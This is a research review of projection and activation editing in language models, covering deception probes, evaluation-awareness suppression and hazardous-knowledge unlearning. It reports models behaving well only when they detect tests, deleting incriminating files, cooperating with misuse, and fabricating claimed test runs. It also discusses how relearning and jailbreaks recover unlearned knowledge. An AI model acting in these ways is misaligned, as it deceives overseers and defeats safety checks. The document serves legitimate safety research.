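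### Changing behaviour through an unused direction

Deleting a direction can change behaviour even when the model doesn't use that direction to represent the concept. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) call this an interpretability illusion in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* and demonstrate it with activation patching, which replaces an activation's component along a direction with its value from another input.

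Their smallest example is a network that copies its input x to its output. Its hidden activation is (x, 0, x), and its output is twice the second number plus the third. The second number is always zero and the first has no effect, so the output depends only on the third. If we patch along the direction (1, 1, 0), scaled to length one, from an input of 5 into an input of 1, the activation changes from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The patch makes it look as if this direction carried the input, although the third number, which actually carries it to the output, is still 1.

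The illusion involves one number that varies with the input but can't affect the output, and another that can affect the output but normally stays constant. Patching along the sum of their directions uses the variation in the first number to change the second.

The same thing happens with projection. Deleting (1, 1, 0) from (x, 0, x) leaves (x/2, −x/2, x), and the output is −x + x = 0 for every input. Anyone who saw only the output would conclude that the edit had deleted x, although the third number is still x.

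Makelov and colleagues also found the illusion in GPT-2 Small. The model had to complete sentences in which Mary and John go to a store and John gives something to someone. The right answer is "Mary", and the model uses the order of the names in doing the task. The researchers searched an MLP layer for a direction that would make the model behave as if the order were reversed, although earlier work had found that this layer contributes little to the task.

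The layer computes 3,072 numbers but passes on only 768 combinations of them, so at least 2,304 dimensions have no effect on its output. We can therefore easily test for the illusion by removing the part of a direction that the layer doesn't pass on and checking whether the patch still works. The table shows how much each patch reduced the model's preference for the right name. Values above 100% mean that the preference reversed on average.

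| What the patch replaced | MLP layer | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The direction found by the search | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Only the part that can affect the task | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

In the MLP layer, removing the disconnected part eliminated most of the effect, and replacing the whole activation slightly strengthened the right answer. The researchers even found a direction with a larger effect after replacing the layer's weights with random numbers. In the residual stream, all three patches had similar effects, as we would expect if the direction carried the order of the names. There, the researchers only approximated the part that can affect the task, based on the attention heads known to contribute most to the model's performance on it.

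Projections usually edit the residual stream, where this illusion is less likely because everything passed between layers at a token goes through it. But the tests take little effort and are worth running whenever the direction was optimised for its effect on behaviour.

### What a clean result would need

Guerner, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing*, propose four criteria for dividing activations into a concept part, which the projection deletes, and a remainder. The score on each criterion compares amounts of information, and a perfect score is 1. The averages below are for LEACE on several concepts in GPT-2 and Llama 2 models. The last column gives the scores for verb number (singular or plural) in the largest GPT-2 model tested.

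| Criterion | What it requires | Average | Verb number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erasure | The remainder has no information about the concept | 0.64 | 0.78 |
| Encapsulation | The deleted part has all the information about the concept | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| Containment | The deleted part has no other information about the next word | 0.77 | 0.87 |
| Stability | The remainder keeps all other information about the next word | 0.83 | 1.00 |

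Correlated features make these quantities hard to measure. If a model used "walk" only in the plural and "go" only in the singular, the choice of verb would reveal its number, so we couldn't remove all information about number without also deleting that choice. Guerner and colleagues avoid this problem by combining the concept part of one text's activation with the remainder of another's, which breaks the correlation. Their erasure score therefore doesn't penalise an edit for leaving the choice of verb intact.

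A change in behaviour is evidence that a model used a concept only if containment and stability are high. LEACE's average containment of 0.77 means that a single deleted direction held about 23% as much other information about the next word as the whole activation did, and losing that information could change behaviour by itself. If behaviour stays the same, we need high erasure to conclude that the model doesn't use the concept, and LEACE's score of 0.64 leaves a lot of information about the concept for the model to use. These scores apply only to the activations that directly predict the next word. If we edited an earlier layer, we would still have to check whether later layers restored the concept.

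Changing the concept's value is a more demanding test than deleting it, because general damage is unlikely to produce one specific new behaviour. Guerner and colleagues took activations from texts that called for a singular verb and replaced the concept part with one from a text that called for a plural verb, and vice versa. Both English models then assigned a higher probability to the verb form that matched the inserted value, almost as reliably as they had originally done for the correct form. The method failed for grammatical gender in a French model, where erasure had also worked poorly.

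The swap worked for verb number even though encapsulation was only about 0.5, so a successful swap doesn't prove that the researchers had found the whole concept. The patches that produced the illusion in GPT-2 were also swaps. The most convincing result would combine high scores on all four criteria with a swap that changes behaviour as predicted, even when restricted to the part of the direction that can affect later layers.

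## Can projection remove deception or a model's awareness of being tested?

Editing a concept direction can change how a model behaves in safety tests, which can be useful, but there is little evidence that it removes deception or awareness of being tested from the model. Deception is also harder to target than gender or part of speech, because researchers disagree about which examples count as deceptive and have very few examples of the kind that worries them most.

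### The case for trying it

Projection takes almost no compute. For an activation of 2,880 numbers, it takes about 11,500 additions, subtractions and multiplications per token, or roughly 400,000 across 36 layers. A model that uses 5 billion weights per token already does about 10 billion such operations for each token.

The edit is also reversible, and developers can record and study the part it deletes. Training a model against a lie detector may teach it to lie in ways the detector misses. A fixed edit to a finished model avoids this risk because the model doesn't learn from it.

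Developers might use projection to remove a deception direction from a model that people are using, in the hope that it will deceive them less. They might also use it temporarily, during a safety test, to suppress a model's representation of being tested and find out whether it behaves well only because it recognises the test.

Researchers have had encouraging results with emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on a narrow set of harmful examples, such as bad medical advice, starts to misbehave on unrelated topics. In *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment*, Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2025) took a misalignment direction from one such model and used it to suppress misaligned behaviour in others, including models fine-tuned on different data. Concept ablation fine-tuning also removes unwanted directions, but does so during fine-tuning. However, these models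 had only recently acquired the behaviour, through a short fine-tuning run. Deception that a model learns throughout its training may involve many more directions.

### What goes into a deception direction

Most deception directions come from examples in which researchers told the model to deceive. In *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) trained one probe on scientific facts preceded by an instruction to be honest or dishonest, and another on short role-play scenarios in which a character has a reason to lie or tell the truth. According to *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026), they then tested the probes in scenarios where the model deceived without being told to, such as by concealing insider trading.

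The probe's AUROC was between 0.96 and 0.999 on the test datasets. With the threshold set to give 1% false alarms on ordinary conversations, it caught 95% to 99% of the deceptive responses.

However, a probe can do well without detecting deception if the deceptive examples also differ from the honest ones in some other way. In *Rift* (2026), a probe trained on a small Qwen model's lies about geography perfectly separated lies from honest answers on questions about science and history. But all the lies followed a prompt that began by proposing a fiction game, while all the honest answers followed short, direct questions. *Rift* acknowledges that the probe may have learned to recognise the fiction game.

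This kind of confound matters more for projection than for detection. Suppose deception moves an activation by (1, 0) and role-play moves it by (0, 3). If every deceptive example is also a role-play, the difference in means is (1, 3). Deleting that direction makes the averages equal, so the edit passes every linear test on these examples. But if the model deceives someone outside any role-play, the edit removes little of the deception. It turns the deception vector from (1, 0) into (0.9, −0.3), which is still 95% as long, whereas it shortens the role-play vector by 68%.

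### Probes that follow instructions instead of truth

von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, tested what existing probes respond to. They had three models answer yes-or-no questions in two ways, once as a helpful assistant and once as one of 15 characters who reject basic facts, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. This produced 8,916 answers. They counted an answer as a lie if it contradicted what the default assistant would say.

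In the first test, each answer came after the prompt that produced it, so a probe could succeed just by recognising the character prompt. In the second, both the true and the false answer came after the character prompt. A third test put truth in conflict with following instructions. For example, the model was told to give the sum of 7 and 6 in square brackets, but the right answer was in round brackets and the wrong one in square brackets.

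The table shows AUROCs for Llama 3.3 70B. A score below 0.5 means the probe tended to rate false answers as more truthful than true ones.

| Training examples | Different prompts | Same character prompt | Truth against instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts after an instruction to be honest or dishonest (Goldowsky-Dill) | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Role-play with a reason to lie or not (Goldowsky-Dill) | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.393 |
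| "Yes" or "No" to "Are you being deceptive?" (Goldowsky-Dill) | 0.196 | 0.655 | 0.956 |
| "Yes" or "No" to "Did you lie?" after an answer | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| True and false answers to the same prompts | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
| Simple facts, some with an instruction to answer falsely | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

The last row shows a probe that von Klinski and colleagues designed themselves. Its training examples include questions for which the instructions demand the wrong answer, so following instructions no longer goes together with telling the truth. Its perfect score on the third test is unsurprising, since they built the training set to address this problem. Its high score with the character prompts is better evidence that separating truthfulness from following instructions helped.

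Deleting a direction that fails the third test might damage the model's representation of whether it is following instructions but leave much of its representation of truth intact. Fixing the known confounds may not be enough either. In Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe was almost perfect on all the tests for specific confounds, but scored 0.171 when both answers followed the same character prompt. von Klinski and colleagues conclude that other confounds probably remain undiscovered.

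There may also be no single deception direction. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) found that the best universal probe raised AUROC by only 0.032, while matching a probe to each type of deception raised it by 0.108. They chose the matching probes after seeing the results, which favours the higher figure, but their experiments on synthetic data suggest that it is achievable when the type is known in advance. The choice of instructions used to train the probe explained 70.6% of the variation in performance. Two teams that each remove "the deception direction" could therefore be removing quite different directions.

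### How badly a direction can transfer

Harmful requests are easier to label than deception, so we can measure more cleanly what happens when the context changes. Karlekar and colleagues trained probes on data in which 95% of the harmful requests used a disguise, such as role-play, and 95% of the harmless ones were direct. They tested the probes on data with the same pattern, with no pattern, and with the pattern reversed.

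In Gemma-2B, the difference in means identified harmful requests with 94.7% accuracy on data with the same pattern, 69.3% with no pattern and 44.0% with the pattern reversed. Karlekar and colleagues developed a method called CARE, which learns one direction shared by all contexts and a separate correction for each. Its shared direction scored 91.0%, 86.8% and 81.5%. But CARE needs examples of both labels in each context, which deception datasets tend to lack. It also did poorly in one layer of a Qwen model, where the shared direction fell to 44.5% when the pattern was reversed, although the difference in means fell further, to 24.0%.

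A direction can control behaviour well even if it detects the concept poorly. Karlekar and colleagues tested their refusal directions on 400 requests from a new dataset, half of them harmful. They edited the activations to make the model refuse harmless requests and comply with harmful ones. They then divided the probability of the expected opening words by that of the opposite ones, so a ratio below 1 means that the edit reversed which opening was more likely.

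| Direction, in Gemma-2B | Accuracy at detecting harm | Ratio after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal direction from Arditi and colleagues | 50.0% | 0.016 |
| Difference in means | 65.2% | 0.018 |
| Linear probe | 65.7% | 0.348 |
| CARE, shared direction | 79.7% | 0.011 |

The linear probe and the difference in means were about equally good at detecting harm, but the ratio was about 20 times lower for the difference in means. The direction from Arditi and colleagues was no better than guessing at detection, possibly because of a badly placed threshold, yet it was one of the best at changing behaviour. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* also reports a mismatch between how well directions detect deception and how well they control it. A high AUROC is therefore not good evidence that deleting a direction will stop a model from deceiving, nor does a large change in behaviour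 show that the direction represents deception.

### Suppressing awareness of being tested

The most relevant experiments on finished models come from Anthropic, which publishes a report called a system card with each major release of its Claude models. The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* describes a model whose output often included statements that it was being tested. Researchers call this evaluation awareness, and it makes good behaviour in a test hard to interpret.

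Anthropic built vectors related to evaluation awareness in two ways. Some were features from a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations down into many features that people can try to interpret. One of these features responded to fake or suspicious content. Four other vectors were differences between the activations for paired prompts. For example, one prompt described an AI in a simulated conversation for testing, and the other described an AI talking with a user.

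The edit was a fixed subtraction, x' = x − αv, which shifts every activation by the same amount. Suppose v has unit length and x·v averages 3 when the model represents its situation as a test and 1 when it doesn't. Subtracting 2v changes these averages to 1 and −1. The average during tests is now what it normally is outside them, so behaviour may change. But the gap between the averages is still 2, and a new linear probe would detect the concept as easily as before. Projection would have made both averages 0, so these experiments don't show what happens when the direction is erased.

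Each test scenario gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an opportunity to do something wrong, such as deleting evidence of its own misconduct. The table shows how often the model mentioned being tested and how often it took a misaligned action.

| Test | Mentioned being tested, no edit | Misaligned, no edit | Misaligned, awareness suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypots (100 invented scenarios) | Over 80% | 0% | 0% to 9%, depending on the vector |
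| Research sabotage (50 scenarios) | 100% | 0% | Up to a few percent |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% |

On the honeypots, every vector reduced how often the model mentioned being tested. Most vectors produced misaligned actions in none of the scenarios or in 1% to 5% of them, and the highest rate was 8% to 9%. Anthropic also tested ten random features of the same size as a control. These reduced mentions of testing by less and never produced a misaligned action, so the size of the disturbance alone doesn't explain the result.

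A model that takes no misaligned actions in 100 scenarios could still have a true rate of up to about 3%, so a vector that produced one or two such actions may have had no effect. The 8% to 9% result is more convincing, but it's the highest from a set of vectors. In the sabotage test, the increase came from only one or a few scenarios out of 50.

Without any edit, the older Claude Sonnet 4 took misaligned actions in about 11% of the honeypots and over 40% of the sabotage scenarios. Suppressing awareness in Sonnet 4.5 never raised its rate of misaligned actions above Sonnet 4's. Anthropic concludes that Sonnet 4.5's good behaviour depends partly on evaluation awareness, and that its improvement during training probably has several causes, some unrelated to awareness. An earlier training checkpoint of Sonnet 4.5 was more sensitive to the edits, some of which made it behave worse than Sonnet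 4 on the honeypots.

### What the suppression may have changed

In one honeypot, the unedited model refused to delete incriminating files, and its output didn't mention a test. With one of the vectors subtracted, the model deleted them. This suggests that the unedited model may have represented the situation as a test anyway. But the edited model also wrote none of its usual reasoning before deleting the files. Anthropic suggests that the edit may have made it take whatever actions were available, or may have made it reason less well.

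The vectors may also contain something besides evaluation awareness. Anthropic thinks they probably don't include a representation of ethical behaviour, because the prompts used to build them don't mention good or bad behaviour. A loss of suspicion seems harder to rule out, since subtracting the feature for fake or suspicious content could make a model less wary of dubious requests, whether or not it takes them for tests. The misbehaviour fits this explanation, because in longer simulated conversations the edited model mostly went along with harmful instructions and showed no sign of pursuing its own goals.

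Results for a later model followed a similar pattern. Anthropic subtracted three vectors from the activations of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview: one for recognising tests, one for being monitored, and one for behaving differently when observed. The largest increase was in cooperation with users who wanted to misuse the model. Deception scores rose only slightly, and no conversation scored above 4 out of 10. The control vectors had little or no effect. They were better matched this time because they came from pairs of similar sentences unrelated to safety, such as a train arriving at a station and a train leaving it.

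Neither kind of control tests whether a related concept would have the same effect. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) made this comparison in gpt-oss-20b, though it added features instead of subtracting them. Adding sycophancy features increased evaluation awareness about as much as adding scheming-related features, which a random control would not have shown. A useful extra control for the Claude experiments would be a vector for suspicion in settings unrelated to tests.

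Evidence from other models is mixed. *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) deleted an evaluation-awareness direction from a 49-billion-parameter Llama-based model, and the rate of self-preserving answers hardly changed. Pushing the activations the other way, to increase awareness, lowered the rate from 56.7% to 39.9%. If self-preserving answers had been rare only because the model recognised the test, deleting the direction should have made them more common. But only 0.8% of the unedited answers contained words associated with awareness, so the model may have had almost no awareness to delete.

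Telling a model that it is not being evaluated can reduce its test-specific behavior more than editing its activations does. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) studied a model that outputs a particular marker more often when a prompt looks like an evaluation. Adding a statement that the scenario was not an evaluation reduced the marker to nearly zero on every dataset, and no vector did as well. A statement that the model was in deployment had a much weaker effect, perhaps because a deployed model can still be evaluated.

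These methods are also limited because strong edits can disrupt a model's output. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), adding a probe's direction made models talk more about being tested, but the effect varied widely between models, and Qwen3-32B returned empty answers at some strengths and layers. Anthropic used a strength of 0.1 for Mythos Preview because that was roughly the highest strength that didn't produce strange output. Some awareness of being tested could therefore remain because removing more would break the model.

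### Awareness that the vectors miss

To judge whether an edit has removed evaluation awareness, we need a measure that doesn't depend on the vector we edited. Anthropic tested Mythos Preview with an activation verbaliser, which describes activations in words. It classified 7.6% of the model's turns in simulated audits as showing awareness, and in most of these the model didn't mention it. A difference-in-means probe agreed only weakly with the verbaliser. The verbaliser may be wrong, which would leave us without a good independent test. If it is right, much of the awareness lies outside the probe's direction, and projecting out that direction wouldn't remove it.

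Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 reports similar disagreements. Three vectors could separate real coding sessions from invented audit scenarios with no working software environment, but not from audits built out of real sessions. The model told those audits apart from real sessions better than the vectors did when it was asked afterwards how likely each transcript was to be a test. Anthropic attributes the disagreement to the real transcripts used for comparison, which Sonnet 5 had not produced itself, and warns that probes may encode spurious concepts. The follow-up question is also an imperfect measure, because it can lead the model to work out something it hadn't represented earlier.

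Evaluation awareness doesn't always improve behaviour. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 describes cases in which an early version of the model took an unauthorised action even though a tool for reading activations indicated that it represented its environment as fake and the opening for the action as part of a test. Suppressing awareness could make misbehaviour less common in such cases. If it makes misbehaviour more common in others, an average over many scenarios can hide both effects.

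### Why deception is harder to delete than gender

Whether a statement is a lie depends on what the speaker believes. Let b be +1 if the model represents a claim as true and −1 if it represents it as false. Let s be +1 if the model asserts the claim and −1 if it denies it. Then b and s are equal in an honest statement and opposite in a lie. If all four combinations are equally common, the average of (b, s) is (0, 0) for both lies and honest statements. Projection then has no difference in means to remove, and the activations satisfy linear guardedness before any edit, as in the earlier example with four clusters. A nonlinear layer can still detect every lie by checking whether b and s match.

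Probes find linear traces of lying in real models, so some layer may compute this comparison and write the result along a separate direction. Deleting that direction leaves b and s in place, and a later layer could compare them again. To prevent this, we would have to delete what the model represents as true or what it is about to say, and a model missing either one would be useless because it needs both to answer honestly. Gender can also return through clues in the text, such as "her husband", but a developer could remove those clues without making the model ignorant.

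Removing evaluation awareness raises the same difficulty. The text of a scenario contains the evidence that it is a test, such as an implausible company, a convenient gap in the monitoring, or a file that happens to prove misconduct. Projecting out one direction leaves this evidence available to later layers, which can also use anything the model has already written about the scenario.

Labeling a response as deceptive also requires knowing what the model believes. To determine this, von Klinski and colleagues had the model answer each question five times as a helpful assistant, and kept only questions on which its answers agreed with the facts. This works for questions like the shape of the Earth, but it's less clear how to determine what a model believes about its own intentions, or about whether a user would object to a shortcut.

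Researchers can also agree on what a model believes and still disagree about whether it is lying. When system prompts asked Mythos 5.1 to assert that the Moon landing was faked, it wrote in its reasoning that the claim was false, but often complied because it rated the request as low in harm. This is a lie under von Klinski and colleagues' definition, but someone who had asked for a conspiracy theorist's monologue would consider it following instructions. A direction fitted on such examples may capture acting as well as deception, much as the brain decoder for deception also responded to selfishness.

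Developers worry most about a model that deceives them for its own reasons and takes care not to get caught, but successful deception of this kind leaves no labelled examples. Searching for examples with an existing probe is difficult when they are rare. Suppose 1 response in 10,000 is deceptive, and the probe catches 95% of deceptive responses but wrongly flags 1% of honest ones. Out of 10,000 responses, it would flag about 100 honest ones and 1 deceptive one, so a difference in means computed from the flagged group would mostly reflect the probe's mistakes.

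### When reducing a behaviour is enough

Someone who wants a more honest assistant may not care whether it could still lie. An early version of Mythos 5.1 rewrote a computer opponent for a browser game and reported that one strategy had won decisively "in my runs", although it hadn't run anything. The activation-reading tool described the passage as fabricated. If deleting a direction halved such fabrications and did little damage, users would benefit even if new probes could still detect every one that remained.

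As with derailing, a partial reduction isn't enough when a single failure could be disastrous. Suppose a model would attempt sabotage in 1% of 1,000 independent opportunities, and an edit reduces this to 0.1%. The expected number of attempts falls from 10 to 1, but the chance of at least one attempt only falls from nearly 100% to 63%. A model that chooses when to attempt sabotage would make this worse, because the remaining attempts might be those least like the examples used to fit the edit.

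Deleting a deception direction could also make a model worse at legitimate tasks, because the same representation might help it write a detective story or recognise a fraudulent email. Developers would need to test these abilities separately, since a lower rate of lying wouldn't show whether the model had lost them.

For safety tests, partial suppression can be informative even if much of the awareness survives. If misbehaviour rises well above the rate with matched control vectors, the unedited score probably made the model look better behaved than it is under other conditions. The absence of a rise is much weaker evidence, because the vector may have missed the awareness or the edit may have been too small. More realistic tests avoid some of this uncertainty. The verbaliser found signs of evaluation awareness in Mythos Preview in about 0.3% of roughly 2,700 turns from real coding sessions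 at Anthropic, compared with 7.6% in the simulated audits. Among the Sonnet 5 audits, only those built from real sessions could not be distinguished from ordinary use with the vectors.

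## Can projection remove hazardous knowledge?

Projection can probably stop a model from answering some questions about a hazardous subject, but it is unlikely to remove the underlying knowledge. A direction for the subject is fairly easy to find because we can label texts by subject more reliably than we can label deception. But that direction only marks what a text is about, and projecting it out of the activations doesn't change the weights, where the facts are stored. Researchers seem to have tested plain projection very little for this purpose, so most of the evidence comes from related methods that change the weights.

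### A subject and the facts within it

Suppose a model stores the winner of each of 1,000 baseball games. One number in its activations, m, is 1 when the text is about baseball and 0 otherwise. Each game also has its own number, k, which is 1 when the text mentions that game and 0 otherwise. A later layer has one neuron per game, which computes ReLU(m + k − 1). When the result is above zero, the neuron adds the winner's name to the output.

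If we project out m, every neuron computes ReLU(0 + 1 − 1) = 0, and the model can't output any winner's name. But all 1,000 names are still in the weights. A little more training on ten of the games could bring back the other 990, because the easiest way to get the ten right is to put a constant 1 back where m used to be, and every neuron takes that number as input.

A probe would not detect this, because after the projection no activation contains any winner's name. Even a nonlinear probe trained on half of the games would learn nothing about the other half. Linear guardedness doesn't help either, because it covers only the label "about baseball", not the 1,000 results.

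Real models don't store facts this neatly, but the same problem arises in practice. *Graph Propagated Projection Unlearning* (2026), which studies image and audio classifiers, notes that projection at run time blocks the output, but the model still encodes the class it was supposed to forget. Its full method therefore also retrains some of the weights.

### Passing the first tests

*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced the standard test of hazardous knowledge, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP). Its multiple-choice questions cover biology, computer security and chemistry. Each has four options, so random guessing gives 25% accuracy. The paper lists 4,157 questions, while *Exploration Hacking* (2026) lists 3,668 for the public dataset.

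The public questions cover knowledge close to the hazardous kind, and experts removed anything sensitive. To check that this proxy works, Li and colleagues tested two models on 122 biology questions they had withheld as too sensitive. Both models scored about the same on these as on the public questions, before and after unlearning.

They also proposed an unlearning method, now usually called RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning). It trains a few layers of the model with two aims:

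- On hazardous text, the activations should move a set distance along a chosen vector.
- On ordinary text, the activations should stay as they were.

In this first version, the vector was the difference between the model's activations on two prompts, one calling it a novice at the subject and the other calling it an expert. Later versions use a random vector. RMU adds a vector rather than removing one as projection does, and it builds the change into the model's weights.

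RMU did well in its first tests. In Zephyr, a model with 7 billion parameters, accuracy fell from 65.5% to 29.3% on the biology questions and from 42.9% to 24.9% on the computer security questions. Accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%, although the model lost much of its introductory knowledge of virology and computer security. Linear probes on the hidden activations did barely better than guessing. An automated search for prompts that would extract an answer succeeded within 50 steps on an unedited 34-billion-parameter model, but produced only gibberish after 2,500 steps on the version edited with RMU.

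Li and colleagues took the probe results as a sign that RMU does more than hide the knowledge. But the edited baseball model would also pass a multiple-choice test and a probe. Some of the same researchers later used hand-written jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards, to get hazardous information out of RMU models.

### Retraining on other facts

*Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) defines removal by whether the weights after unlearning would be predictably different if the fact had been different. For example, the World Health Organization was founded in 1948. If a founding date of 1949 would have led to predictably different weights after unlearning, the weights still contain information about the date.

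We can't rerun history, so they approximate this with a retraining test:

1. Collect facts that nobody could work out from one another, such as the years of unrelated events.
2. Apply the unlearning method to all of them.
3. Retrain the model on four fifths of the facts and test it on the rest.

If the facts are gone, retraining the model on some of them shouldn't help it recall the others. As a check, Deeb and Roger gave the same retraining to a model that had never been trained on their invented birthdays. It got at most 31.2% of the held-out birthdays right, not far above the 25% expected from guessing.

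They tested RMU and two other methods, mainly on Llama 3 8B. For facts learned in pretraining, the unlearned models recovered at least 88% of the accuracy that the original model had after the same retraining. This figure slightly overstates how much knowledge was recovered, because part of any multiple-choice score comes from guessing. If the original model scored 60%, an unlearned model at 88% of that would score about 53%. That is 79% of the way from guessing (25%) to the original score, so retraining would still have recovered most of the knowledge.

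Unlearning worked better on the invented birthdays, which the researchers had first taught the model. With two of the three methods, the unlearned model recovered less than 35% of the original model's accuracy. Tests that use newly taught facts may therefore make unlearning look more robust than it is.

As with probes, a failed recovery is weaker evidence than a successful one, because if a method hid each fact in a different part of the network, retraining on some facts might not uncover the others. The test also requires independent facts, so we can't use it to check whether a model has lost a general skill such as programming.

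*LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) found the same weakness after retraining 11 unlearned versions of Llama-3.1-8B. Accuracy on the WMDP questions rose by 27 percentage points for RMU and by 30 for a variant of it. Some versions recovered little, but only because unlearning had already badly damaged their general abilities, so resistance to retraining counts in a method's favor only if the model keeps those abilities.

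According to *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026), training a model on harmless data that doesn't overlap with the forgotten content can bring that content back. An attacker may therefore not need hazardous material to retrain on, and a user could undo the unlearning by accident.

Indirect questions can also recover knowledge that was supposedly erased. A model that no longer says who won a baseball game might still correctly name the winner's home stadium. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026) found that, for five methods including RMU, such multi-step questions recovered more of the erased facts than direct questions did in most of the models tested.

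### Changing the output probabilities

*Erasing Conceptual Knowledge from Language Models* (Gandikota, Feucht and colleagues, 2024) describes ELM (Erasure of Language Memory), a method that starts from what the model should write instead. ELM compares the model's next-word probabilities after two prompts, one presenting the writer as an expert and the other as a novice, and shifts the model towards the novice probabilities.

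For example, suppose the model is finishing "The game was won by" and gives "Boston" and "the" a probability of 50% each. Writing as an expert, it would give them 60% and 40%, and writing as a novice, 20% and 80%. ELM multiplies each original probability by the novice's probability divided by the expert's, which gives 0.5 × 20/60 ≈ 0.17 for "Boston" and 0.5 × 80/40 = 1 for "the". Rescaled to add up to 100%, these become 14% and 86%. ELM then trains a small set of extra weights in the early layers to reproduce the new probabilities.

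On Llama 3 8B Instruct, ELM lowered accuracy on the WMDP biology questions from 71.3% to 32.2%, while RMU lowered it to 46.2%. ELM also lowered accuracy on MMLU from 63.7% to 61.6%. Linear probes on a Zephyr model edited with ELM had close to chance accuracy. But a model can learn to produce novice-like text while retaining the hazardous knowledge, and ELM performed poorly when other researchers retrained the edited models.

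### Editing features in the weights

*Precise In-Parameter Concept Erasure in Large Language Models* (Gur-Arieh, Suslik and colleagues, 2025) introduces a method called PISCES. The output of an MLP layer is a sum of stored vectors, each multiplied by how strongly its neuron fires. PISCES uses a sparse autoencoder to split these vectors into features and picks out the features that promote words related to the subject being erased. It then sets those features to negative values in the vectors that contain them most strongly. PISCES is closer to projection than RMU is, but it changes only selected vectors in the weights.

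They erased 11 subjects, including Harry Potter, guns and baseball, and asked open-ended questions about them. They then retrained the models on texts about each subject, leaving out any text that contained the answers. The table gives Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy as a percentage of the unedited model's.

| Method | After erasure | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| PISCES | 7.7% | 65.4% |
| RMU | 8.3% | 93.2% |
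| ELM | 21.2% | 103.1% |

PISCES held up better than the other two methods, although the model regained nearly two thirds of its original accuracy. In a smaller Gemma model, accuracy after PISCES rose from 14.3% to 51.5%. PISCES worked best on subjects for which the autoencoder had a clear feature, such as golf and baseball, and worse on those for which it didn't, such as uranium.

### Editing token embeddings

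Suslik, Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Don't Forget Your Embeddings*, suggest that erased knowledge returns partly because most methods ignore the token embeddings. If the embedding for "Hogwarts" still encodes a link to wizards and schools, the model can relearn Harry Potter more easily. Their method, EMBER, finds directions that the embeddings of a few related tokens share, and subtracts those that belong to the subject being removed.

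EMBER's effect depends on the direction it removes as well as the choice of tokens. EMBER on its own reduced Llama's accuracy on multiple-choice questions about 18 subjects from 84.4% to 45.8%, while adding random noise to the same embeddings only reduced it to 76.9%.

EMBER changes at most 174 tokens in Llama, or 0.14% of the vocabulary, but the edit can still affect other uses of those tokens. A Gemma model that had forgotten Harry Potter could still describe Prince Harry, but a Llama model that had forgotten Valentine's Day got stuck in a loop when asked to suggest a romantic movie.

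The combination most resistant to retraining in this study includes a form of projection. Besides applying EMBER, Suslik and colleagues broke the MLP activations into features and projected the subject's features out of the MLP weights across layers. After both edits, accuracy was 29.1%, and retraining raised it to only 35%. Projection alone was not enough, leaving accuracy at 43.8% before retraining. The combination also lowered MMLU accuracy from 65.0% to 60.4%.

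This is the best evidence that projection can help remove knowledge. However, the method is quite different from deleting one direction at one layer, and it was tested on subjects like Harry Potter and World War II, many of which have their own names and vocabulary. Hazardous biology uses mostly the same words as ordinary biology, so editing its tokens would probably do more damage.

### Why retraining undoes some changes first

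Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, offer an explanation for the quick recovery. Activations vary a lot along a few dominant directions and only slightly along the rest. Unlearning mostly changes the dominant directions, and so does retraining. In a simplified model of training, they derive that the share of a change that retraining reverses is about

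1 − exp(−cσ²T)

where σ² is the variance of the activations along the direction, T is the amount of retraining and c is a constant. If retraining has reversed 90% of a change along one direction, it has reversed only about 2% of a change along a direction with a hundredth of the variance.

They therefore use projection to choose which directions unlearning acts on. Before computing the distance between the activations and the unlearning target, they project out the dominant directions, so that training has to change the others. This hardly helped RMU on the WMDP questions, but on questions about the years of historical events it lowered accuracy after retraining from 64.3% to 54.9%. The lowest accuracies after retraining came from combining this projection with a method that pushes MLP outputs to be orthogonal to their original values and also projects dominant directions out of the weight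 updates.

The table compares multiple-choice accuracies from Xiao and colleagues and from Suslik and colleagues, all for versions of Llama 3.1 8B. Guessing gives 25%.

| Test | Method | Original | After unlearning | After retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology | RMU | 64.0% | 26.7% | 49.8% |
| WMDP biology | Best combination from Xiao and colleagues | 64.0% | 22.8% | 26.4% |
| 18 ordinary subjects | RMU | 84.4% | 22.8% | 70% |
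| 18 ordinary subjects | RMU and EMBER | 84.4% | 22.2% | 47% |
| 18 ordinary subjects | Weight projection and EMBER | 84.4% | 29.1% | 35% |

In the second row, accuracy stayed near guessing after retraining, while MMLU accuracy was 64.5%, compared with 65.1% for the original model. Most of this resistance to retraining came from projecting the weight updates, an earlier technique that held the score to 29.7% without the new step. The main results cover only one kind of attack with limited retraining, and Xiao and colleagues leave jailbreaks to future work.

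The directions they avoid include the average activation on the hazardous text. When they stopped treating this average separately, accuracy on the biology questions after retraining was 35.4% instead of 26.4%. A difference in means contains the same average. If retraining easily restores whatever lies along it, then the simplest projection, a weight edit that deletes only the difference in means, may be one of the easiest to undo, though they didn't test this.

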